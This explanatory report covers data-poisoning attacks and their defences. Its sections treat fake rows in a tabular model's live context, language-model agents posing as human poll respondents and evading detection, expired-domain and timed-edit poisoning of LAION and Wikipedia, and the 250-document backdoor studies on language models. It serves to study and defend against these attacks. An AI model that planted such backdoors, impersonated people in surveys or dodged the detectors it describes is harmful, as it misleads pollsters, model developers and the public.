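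An attacker can poison a foundation model's data just before a prediction if the model reads a table that staff are still writing to. For example, a clerk who records loan outcomes can apply for a loan, insert a copy of the application marked "repaid", get the prediction and delete the copy. Database functions that predict directly from a table can read live data in this way. If the operator instead fixes the context once and reuses it, the attacker has to insert the false row before the context is fixed, just as poison in a trained model has to be in place before the next training run.

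Prior Labs' software can also process the context once and store the result to save time. A false row added later would then have no effect until someone rebuilt the store, but one already included would continue to affect predictions after someone deleted it from the table. Other systems select only the most similar rows from a large table for each prediction. An exact copy is certain to be selected, and fewer genuine rows are there to offset it, although these are the closest ones. Alparslan did not test this kind of selection, or contexts anywhere near a million rows.

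### Why accuracy checks miss the change

For the other test rows, the average AUC changed by no more than 0.001 with any number of false rows, and by no more than about 0.010 on any one dataset. The few larger shifts in single contexts all came from three datasets in which one class was rare, so the score depended on a handful of rows.

A bank that monitors accuracy would see even less, because one flipped prediction among 10,000 applications changes the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and the bank learns the prediction was wrong only when the loan fails. Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer wouldn't reliably help either. When three false rows flipped a TabPFN prediction, the model gave the true label a probability of only 4% on average, so it looked confident.

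### Access, records and a check before each prediction

Alparslan proposes three safeguards. The first is to allow only people who need to record cases to write to the table, and to protect the programs that assemble the context in the same way, since they select the rows the model reads. This stops most outsiders but not the clerk, whose job requires write access.

The second is to save a trace of each prediction, including its context and the source of the rows. Without a trace, nobody can reproduce a decision after the attacker has deleted the false row. A trace that survives the deletion might also deter insiders, because they would know that an investigator could find the row later.

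The third is to check the context before every prediction, because any new row might be the target. Defences such as TRIM clean a file before training, but a table in constant use has no such pause for cleaning. Alparslan's check searches the context for rows that match the new one in every column. It needs no model or threshold, and it found the false rows in every attack.

Without an attack, the check raised an alarm for 2% of test rows on average. It raised almost no false alarms on 19 of the 30 datasets, but it flagged 29% of rows in the mammography data and 19% in the wine data, because many genuine records there are identical. An alarm is therefore a reason to review the prediction, and an operator with data like these would have many predictions to review. Reporting only duplicates whose labels disagree would cut the average false alarm rate from 2% to 1%, but would not remove any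 of the false alarms on the mammography data. It would also miss most successful attacks, because the targets whose predictions flip usually have no genuine duplicate for the false copy to contradict.

The check's perfect score depends on the attacker using exact copies. Changing the last decimal place of one value would evade it. Alparslan did not measure how often near copies flip a prediction, but both models compare rows by similarity, so a tiny change may barely weaken the attack. A check for near matches would need a rule for how close is suspicious, and many honest applicants in a table of ordinary loans resemble one another.

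## Automated respondents in opinion polls

Election forecasts usually start from opinion polls. Many online polls are "opt-in", meaning that anyone can join a panel and collect a small reward for each survey they answer. All of the data therefore comes from strangers, some of whom lie about who they are and some of whom may be software.

### A respondent made from a language model

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, PNAS, 2025) describes a program that completes online surveys as an invented person. One part of the program converts the survey page, including sound and pictures, into text. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests, then chooses an answer. Its instructions specify the person's age, sex, race, education, income, state and party, and require it to stay consistent with its earlier answers. The first part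 then enters the answer at a human pace, with mouse movements and typing errors.

Pollsters use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a certain option, to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, had an AI program answer 20 published checks as 300 invented people. Only 10 of the 6,000 answers were wrong, a pass rate of 99.8%. None of the invented people claimed to have visited the moon. When a question asked for something that language models do easily and most people can't, such as writing code in FORTRAN, the program declined 97.7% of the time. It was less convincing on state capitals. It got 74.8% right, which Westwood considers too good for a typical person.

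To save time, Westwood generated these answers without the part of the program that types and moves the mouse. The 99.8% figure therefore covers only the program's answers, not its behaviour on the page, which survey companies can also monitor. He separately showed the whole program filling in a survey on Qualtrics, a common survey platform.

Running the program on a typical survey cost about 5 cents and would have earned $1.50. When Westwood added one sentence telling it to favour Republicans, the share of its responses choosing the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38.3% to 97.3%, while the mix of party affiliations it reported hardly changed.

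Westwood then calculated how many false answers would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, and it would have taken between 10 and 52 false answers, depending on the poll. It would have taken 55 to 97 to put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. He used published results and sent no false answers to the pollsters.

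### Twenty-one answers in a poll of 1,000

Suppose 490 of 1,000 respondents choose A, 470 choose B and 40 choose neither. If 21 false respondents join and all choose B, B leads by 491 to 490. The false respondents make up 2.1% of the enlarged sample. In a poll of 10,000 with the same percentages, an attacker would need 201 false answers, so the share of false answers matters more here than their number.

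The usual margin of error for one candidate's share is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of respondents. For A's 49% it is 3.1 percentage points. If a pollster drew many random samples of 1,000 from the same electorate, about 95% of them would put A within 3.1 points of A's true support. The formula covers only random sampling error. It assumes that all n respondents are randomly chosen voters, so it doesn't account for answers from anyone else. The 21 false answers slightly reduce the margin, from 3.10 to 3.06 points, because they increase n.

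A careful reader would have called this poll a tie before and after the attack, because the margin of error for the gap between two candidates is about 6 points. But 84 false answers, 7.7% of the enlarged sample, would give B a lead of 5.9 points, just outside that margin. A bigger sample doesn't help if the share of false answers stays the same. With 10,000 respondents, the margin of error for one candidate falls to about 1 point, but the attack still moves the lead by 2 points.

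### What weighting and averaging can repair

Pollsters weight their samples so that under-represented groups count for more and over-represented groups count for less. This corrects for a shortage of real young people, for example, but it assumes that respondents describe themselves truthfully. Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, warns in a set of slides that this may not hold for some groups.

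Weighting can reduce the number of false respondents an attacker needs. Suppose that people under 30 are 20% of the electorate but only 100 of the 1,000 respondents, and that they split between A and B like everyone else. The pollster counts each of them twice. If the false respondents all claim to be under 30, each of them also counts almost twice, and 11 are enough to put B ahead. If they claimed to belong to a group with too many respondents, weighting would reduce their influence instead. Weighting by party wouldn't expose Westwood's program, which reported a believable party and changed only the opinions it gave.

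Averaging several polls reduces random error and dilutes a single bad poll. Thirty false answers in a sample of 1,530 move that poll's lead by about 2 points, but they move the lead in a ten-poll average by only 0.2 points if the other nine polls are clean. Westwood simulated an attacker who reaches five of ten polls. Fewer than 30 false answers in each could turn a narrow lead in the average into a statistical tie without making any of the five look unusual. Pollsters who buy respondents from the same marketplace may also share false accounts, and their errors would then not cancel out.

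Pollsters who invent their data can also distort polling averages. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted doing so in October 2026. The New York Times and other aggregators had used its figures, and one aggregator removed 17 of its polls. Another aggregator, FiftyPlusOne, had exposed the firm by examining its raw data. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Neal Rothschild, 2026) reports that a different firm had confessed two months earlier to faking results in two races. Neither firm needed automated respondents to produce false data.

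### False answers from people

Insincere people distorted opt-in polls before language models could take surveys. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) found that such respondents could move approval ratings by several percentage points. In December 2023 an opt-in poll suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls that result almost certainly wrong. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* reports that when Pew put the question to a random sample, very few young people agreed that the Holocaust was a myth.

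The effect of automated respondents on an election question can be hard to predict. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans that Pew ran just after the 2024 election. Before any screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48%, close to the actual result, which Trump won by about 2 points. Removing suspected false respondents gave Harris a lead of 3 to 7 points, depending on the method. The sample had too many real Harris supporters, and false respondents who claimed to have voted for Trump had hidden this. In earlier surveys about the 2020 election, similar respondents had favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points, so Mercer suspects that many simply name the winner. Before an election there is no winner to name, so a forecaster can't tell which way they will lean.

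Mercer found probable AI text in only 1% of answers to an open question. But he counted just the answers written in an obvious AI style, and the data is from November 2024.

### How common automated answers are

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood treats a person who asks a chatbot for help, a program that completes one survey from a link, and a program that keeps its own panel account as the same problem. They accept that he showed a program completing a survey, but say that to stay on a panel it would also need a credible account history and would have to pass checks on its device and its behaviour across many surveys. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, although he published the part that generates the answers and held back only the scripts that enter them. One of the five works for the panel company Prolific, and another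 used to advise it.

Chatbot help is easier to measure. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their 712,930 survey submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, they had used it on only 1% of submissions. The study found no increase over more than three years. Published estimates disagree partly because some count people and others count submissions. For example, Westwood cites a survey in which 34.3% of Prolific respondents said that they used AI on open questions, which is a share of people. The matching method depends on volunteers who donate their chat histories, however, and someone running a hundred false accounts is unlikely to volunteer.

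In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for programs answering surveys on seven platforms, using the five tests that best separated programs from 211 people who took the survey in person. Two other comparisons also include Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online tasks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that Prolific paid for and that used Prolific's own detector. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports a five-minute survey of about 50 people on each platform.

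| Source | What the researchers counted | Prolific or several suppliers | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with ChatGPT help | 1% (Prolific) | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents failing any of five tests | 6% (Prolific) | 41% |
| Retraction Watch | Responses flagged by Prolific's detector | under 1% (12 suppliers) | about 16% |
| *A Penny for Your Prompts* | Respondents flagged for using language models | 8% (Prolific) | 83.7% |

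The other five platforms that Zhang and colleagues tested had failure rates of 8.6% to 19.6%. Prolific's 6% was not significantly different from the 2.4% among people who took the survey in person. A failure does not prove that a program gave the answers, because a person at home may paste text from elsewhere. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, claim more than the data show when they write that AI agents are already corrupting such surveys. The psychologist Leib Litman traced many apparent bots to workers abroad with little English who fill in surveys for money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

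Westwood doesn't claim that automated respondents dominate survey panels, and he doubts that anyone can count them exactly. None of these studies reports a real election poll in which automated respondents changed who was ahead.

### Tests of the defences

Mercer tested an identity check that some political pollsters use. His team asked respondents for a name and address and kept only those they could match to a national voter file. After this filtering, the share who said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, a sign of insincere answering, rose from 7% to 12%. About half of respondents refused to give their details, and they were more reliable than those who agreed. Some false respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, though possibly not their own.

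Trap questions worked better in the same test. Pew asked people whether they used an invented social network or had been to the International Space Station, and dropping everyone who said yes to any trap question cut the 7% to 1%. But trap questions mainly catch careless people, and Westwood's program never answered that it had done something impossible.

Behavioural signals look more promising against programs. Zhang and colleagues' best single test examines how a respondent types, including speed, rhythm and pasting. It flagged every commercial AI agent working alone and none of the people tested in person. Other useful tests hid instructions in transparent text that only software reads. Outside experts built six agents without seeing the survey, and all six failed. The five tests missed a third of the attempts in which a person helped ChatGPT Atlas, a commercial agent, through the survey.

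A seventh expert knew all the tests and could practise on them, and the resulting agent escaped detection every time. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent couldn't make money. Someone who wants to change a poll may not mind the loss, since 21 answers would cost about $130. Getting the accounts into the sample would be harder. Prolific has about 102,000 active workers in the United States, and if a poll drew from them at random, an attacker would need some 2,100 false accounts to expect 21 of them to be selected.

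Panel companies' own checks have gaps. Sehgal and colleagues point out that Prolific's detector for AI-written answers covers only open questions, while half of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions included multiple-choice or similar answers. Voting questions are usually multiple choice. Workers were paid for 99.6% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions, including all 60 that the researchers could confirm had broken a ban on AI. Since 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers across studies. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) also found that patterns across all of a respondent's answers can reveal AI use.

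Pew picks home addresses at random and sends invitations by post, so nobody can volunteer or open several accounts. In a 2023 comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, against 1% to 2% in panels recruited by random sampling. Someone on such a panel can still consult a chatbot, as Courtney Kennedy acknowledges in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), but has only one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month on average. Face-to-face interviews with a fresh sample give respondents even less opportunity to use AI, according to *Public opinion trends in American society*. Both kinds of survey still depend on selected people agreeing to take part.

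## Expired web addresses and timed edits in public training collections

The largest public collections of training data can be easier to tamper with than a poll, because their makers reveal in advance where the data will come from or when they will copy it. An attacker who wants to add false answers to a poll needs accounts that the pollster happens to select. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), which appeared at a major security conference in 2024, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues worked out how a stranger could use this advance information and what it would cost. Most earlier research had assumed that the attacker could already change the training data.

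### Lists, copies and archives

A collection of several hundred million pictures is expensive to store and distribute, and distributing it raises copyright and privacy concerns, so its makers publish only a list. Each line gives a picture's web address and a caption, which software has usually taken from the page where the picture appeared. Carlini's talk slides, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, show a line that pairs an address on a blog with the caption "photo of a deer and wildfire". Anyone who wants to train a model downloads the pictures from the listed websites, perhaps years after the list was published.

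LAION-400M (2021) lists 408 million pictures, and COYO-700M (2022) lists 747 million. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded the non-profit organisation LAION in 2021, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). Most people download the pictures with a free program called img2dataset. Downloading all of LAION-400M takes three and a half days, according to the program's manual, PyPI's *img2dataset*.

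Wikipedia forbids programs to scrape the live site. Instead, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, publishes complete copies at fixed times. Each copy contains every article as it stood when the copying program reached it, and everyone who downloads that copy gets the same text. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google.

Common Crawl, another non-profit, uses software to collect pages from the open web and publishes them as an archive. According to its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the crawl of 2 to 18 June 2026 contains 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts. Many other collections start from this archive. LAION (2023) describes its lists as links drawn from Common Crawl, without any images.

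### Buying an expired address

The owner of a website rents its domain name, such as example.org, and if the owner stops paying, anyone can register it. The new owner then controls what every address under that name returns, including the picture addresses already in LAION's list, but can't change the list or the captions. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the makers of the list and a later user see different content at the same address.

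The researchers looked up every domain name in ten collections. They did this from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a name as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked whether a registrar was offering the expired name for sale. The table gives the results for four of the collections.

| Collection | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
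|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

An attacker on a small budget would first buy the domains that host the most pictures per dollar. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million pictures, 0.01% is 40,000 pictures, at about 0.15 cents each per year.

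Older lists generally contain more expired domains, but even a new list can contain some. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would already buy enough expired domains to control 0.1% of it. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

A replaced picture does harm only if someone downloads it after the change. To measure how often this happens, the researchers bought six expired domains from each collection and recorded the requests for a year. They received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other visitors, so they counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on their domains and those pictures made up at least half of its requests there. By this measure, people downloaded LAION-400M at least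 10 times a month and CC-3M at least 29 times. In total, the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They answered every picture request with a "not found" error, so nobody received a false picture.

### What 1,000 replaced pictures can do

An attacker who can't write captions can still use them to choose which pictures to replace. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They picked 1,000 pictures on cheap expired domains whose captions contained a certain word, such as "apple", and replaced them all with a single unrelated picture. A model trained on the altered data is then trained on that picture 1,000 times, each time with a caption that mentions apples. They did this for ten words. They also took ten harmless pictures and paired each with 1,000 captions that LAION had marked as unsafe.

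The researchers then trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text. The model gave the false label to 60% of the ten pictures in the first group. In the second group, 90% of the harmless pictures triggered the filter that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses to block sexual content.

A thousand pictures are only 0.00025% of LAION-400M, one fortieth of what an attacker could buy for $60. But that price is for the cheapest pictures, regardless of their captions. An attacker who needs particular captions has less choice, and the researchers allowed a budget of $1,000 for each group of ten targets. The success rates are also rough, because they come from a single trained model and only 20 targets.

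The researchers looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none. In CC-3M, for which they had the original files, one domain had a new owner and new pictures, but the owner was only showing advertisements. For LAION-400M, they inspected a few thousand of the 5.6 million domains. By August 2022, 183 million of its pictures differed noticeably from the original release, mostly or entirely for innocent reasons, so a few thousand malicious replacements would be hard to spot.

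### Editing Wikipedia just before a copy

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors often remove vandalism within minutes. If a program copies the article for a training collection before they do, the false text stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues call timing an edit this way frontrunning.

At the time of the study, the copying of English Wikipedia began on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each working through its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikimedia published the start time, and the programs' speed hardly changed from one copy to the next. If they reached an article seven hours after the start last time, they would therefore reach it about seven hours after the start this time:

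next copying time ≈ next start + (last copying time − last start)

Wikimedia didn't publish the time at which each article was copied, but it can be estimated from the edit history. If the latest copy of an article includes an edit made at 6:50 but not one made at 9:00, the program copied the article between those times. The program copies the articles in each block in order, so if the copy of the next article lacks an edit made at 7:20, both articles were copied before 7:20. With enough neighbouring articles, the estimate was off by no more than 27 minutes on average. Most predictions of when an article would next be copied were correct to within about 30 minutes.

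The attacker also needs to know how long a false edit is likely to last. The researchers collected 18 months of edits and identified reversions by searching the editors' comments for words such as "revert". About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid.

From these figures, Carlini and colleagues calculated the share of timed edits that would end up in a copy. For each article, they multiplied two numbers and then averaged the results over all articles:

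(1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible copying time, otherwise 0) × (1 − the chance that someone reverts it before the latest possible copying time)

With the best timing, an attacker who made one false edit per article could expect 6.5% of the edits, on average, to survive in the copy. The researchers calculated this figure without making any edits themselves.

The calculation is cautious because it uses the least favourable copying time for each of its two parts and assumes that the attacker tries only once per article. It does leave out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users, which would stop most large attacks. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, but at a success rate of 6.5% an attacker would need several thousand edits to get that many into a copy. Someone planting a falsehood in a few obscure articles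 would attract much less attention and could keep trying.

Of the 35 other language editions of Wikipedia that the researchers examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English edition, with a median rate of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when each article will be copied. Developers of multilingual models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia. The multilingual version of BERT, for example, was trained only on Wikipedia.

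### Hashes and the harmless changes that break them

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same code, but even a slight change gives a different one. With the common SHA-256 method, for example, the code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" with 185f8db3. If a list includes the hash of every picture, the download program can hash each file it receives and discard any that don't match. The new owner of an expired domain has no practical way to make a different picture with the same hash as the original.

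The drawback is that websites often compress, crop or resize their pictures, or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes alters the hash. CC-3M had 3.3 million pictures in 2018. Carlini and colleagues found 2.9 million still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. Requiring matching hashes would have excluded 62% of the available pictures to keep out an attacker who might control 0.01%.

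COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which stay the same or nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. Checking pictures against these hashes would keep most of those with harmless changes, but an attacker can alter a false picture until its hash matches that of the original.

Hashes can't show that a picture was genuine in the first place. If a domain had changed hands before the makers of a list obtained the files they hashed, the new owner's picture would pass the check. Hashes are also useless if nobody checks them. The face collections PubFig and FaceScrub had included hashes for years, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

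The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only on collections that lack hashes, the standard protection. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large collection of the past decade had lacked them. Three more collections without hashes had appeared since the team first made the paper public.

### Random order and a waiting period

Wikimedia could make frontrunning harder by copying articles in a random order. An attacker who didn't know when Wikimedia would copy an article would have to keep the false text there all day. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so a false edit would be present for only about a tenth of a 24-hour copying period. Carlini and colleagues estimate that random ordering would protect 89.5% of articles. The protection would be weaker against an attacker who used several accounts to restore the false text each time an editor removed it.

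Another option is to hold the copy back for a day and apply any corrections that editors make in that time. According to the researchers, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. The text would be a day older, which matters little for training. Wikimedia would also have to decide whose corrections to accept, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete true statements.

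Both percentages are based on edits that someone eventually reverted, so they exclude false statements that no editor ever questions. Neither remedy would keep those statements out of the training data. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attackers could choose articles or languages with few active editors, where corrections take longer.

### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten collections about the problem. Six collections, including LAION-400M and the three parts of the larger LAION-5B, began to publish hashes of their pictures, but COYO-700M did not. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that had made about three quarters of the requests they recorded.

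As of October 2026, this check is still off by default. The manual on PyPI suggests it for users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it also rejects some good pictures. Anyone who downloads LAION-5B with the standard settings therefore has no more protection against a new domain owner than before.

LAION also used its hashes to remove links to illegal images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew the collection. LAION (2024) explains that it had calculated the hashes in March 2023 because of the poisoning study. It compared them with lists of hashes from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. In August 2024 it released the result as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links, to users who give their affiliation and agree to conditions.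 The new version adds no links, so its addresses date from 2022 or earlier, and more of their domains are likely to expire every year.

It is hard to say how many current models depend on these lists. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the makers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. Developers have since disclosed less. The documentation of a 2024 version of Stable Diffusion mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data", according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*.

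Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness in their copies before the paper came out. The main change since then is to the schedule. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, records a decision in January 2026 to stop making the mid-month copy. This cuts an attacker's opportunities from 24 a year to 12, but the entry doesn't give security as a reason, and it doesn't mention using a random order or a waiting period.

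Wikimedia also began to publish a new kind of copy alongside the old one. The new copy is made from a stored table of page histories, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, and the table receives new edits every hour, according to another Phabricator entry. The change could help or hinder an attacker, depending on when the text of each article is fixed. With one known cut-off for all articles, the attacker would no longer have to predict when a program would reach each of them. The old system still produces a widely used file of current articles.

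Wikimedia publishes hashes of its copies, but users reported on Wikimedia Phabricator (2025) that those for English Wikipedia were faulty in September 2025. A correct hash shows only that a download matches the published copy, so it can't reveal a false edit already in that copy.

Common Crawl is harder to protect than either the picture lists or Wikipedia. Each crawl adds about two billion pages, and Common Crawl reports 2.14 billion for August 2026. In the June crawl, 479 million addresses were new, nearly a quarter of the total, so there was no earlier version of those pages to compare them with. Common Crawl also has no moderators whose corrections could be added later. An attacker with a website can leave false pages online until the crawler arrives, as the publisher of a propaganda site does, without buying an expired domain or timing an edit.

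For collections of this kind, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then need many sites instead of one. But this rule would exclude true information that only one site has published, and it would still let through a falsehood copied to enough sites.

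## The 250-document experiment on language models

An attacker who can add text to Common Crawl or a copy of Wikipedia still has to plant enough documents to change a model. Researchers used to express that number as a share of the training text. In a 2024 experiment, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues let their simulated attacker control 0.1% of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share determines the outcome. Their team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. They found that 250 documents were enough for every model size they tried, although the largest model was more than 20 times the size of the smallest.

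### Seventy-two models and one keyword

The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. This came to 12 billion tokens of clean text for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They tested each of these eight combinations of size and data with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents. For each test they trained three models with different random settings, for a total of 72 models.

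The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger, a short made-up keyword. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, then the keyword, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training text. Anthropic says they chose gibberish partly because they could measure it as soon as a model had learned to predict text. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, shows up reliably only after further training.

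To measure success, the team gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the keyword at the end, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. It depends on the probability p of each of the n tokens in the text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of ln p over all n tokens)

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and less probable tokens raise it. Without the keyword, the models' text had a perplexity of about 50 or below. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the keyword raised perplexity by more than 50, because an increase that large meant the text was visibly damaged.

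### A smaller share with the same effect

Models of every size reliably learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none did from 100. The table shows the results for the standard amounts of clean text. The perplexity figures are for the last part of training and are approximate readings from Anthropic's graphs.

| Parameters | Clean text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity |
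|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The share fell about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the effect did not fall with it. If the share had determined the outcome, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were even closer together, with final rises of between 355 and 460.

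The researchers tried three amounts, of which 250 was the middle one, and the real minimum is somewhere between 100 and 250. It may be slightly lower for larger models. In Anthropic's graphs, the output of the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to break down after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the 600-million-parameter model needed 150 to 250. This difference would explain the weaker result in the first row, because the smallest model's training ended soon after it began to learn the backdoor.

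Souly and colleagues suggest that although larger models read more clean text, which could dilute the poison, they also learn more from each example, which could make up for the dilution. But their results suggest that clean text dilutes the poison very little. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether it read 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. Faster learning in larger models can't explain this, because the model's size didn't change. A more likely reason is that the keyword almost never occurs in clean text, so clean text hardly interferes with learning the backdoor.

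### Order, density and fine-tuning

Training from scratch is expensive, so for their next tests the researchers used Pythia, an open-source model whose developers had published copies from many stages of its training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point. This time, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on.

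During training, software adjusts the model's parameters once after each batch of examples, and a batch here held 1,024. When the researchers packed more poisoned samples into each batch, the attack took more of them in total. They suspect that the model has to go through a certain number of adjustments on poisoned data, and packing the samples together gives fewer adjustments for the same number of samples. This effect is unlikely to protect a developer, because an attacker's pages would usually be scattered across a huge collection.

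The timing of the poisoning mattered less. The team inserted batches made up entirely of poisoned samples after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training batches, and each time four poisoned batches were enough for a high success rate. Four batches contain about 4,100 samples, many more than 250, so the number needed can vary with the backdoor and how it is planted.

The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones it took. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples:

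success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Under this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. This small increase is why the paper's title includes the word "near-constant". Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, mattered more than the amount of clean data. It took 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. An attacker who poisons public text doesn't know or control the learning rate.

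Several studies from 2026 also found that the number of poisoned documents matters most. *TARE* (2026) used a smaller Pythia model, with 410 million parameters. With 50 poisoned documents, the attack's success rate was 56% to 79%, depending on the run and on how strictly the researchers defined success. With 250, the rate reached 100% in all three runs, and adding more documents did not change it.

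*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, in which the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold and their share of the data determined whether it stayed hidden. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed the planted behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, the models often showed the behaviour without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easy to discover. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 23 poisoned fine-tuning examples for a reliable backdoor and one with 7 billion needed 15 or fewer, so the larger model was easier to poison.

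### Larger models and harder behaviours

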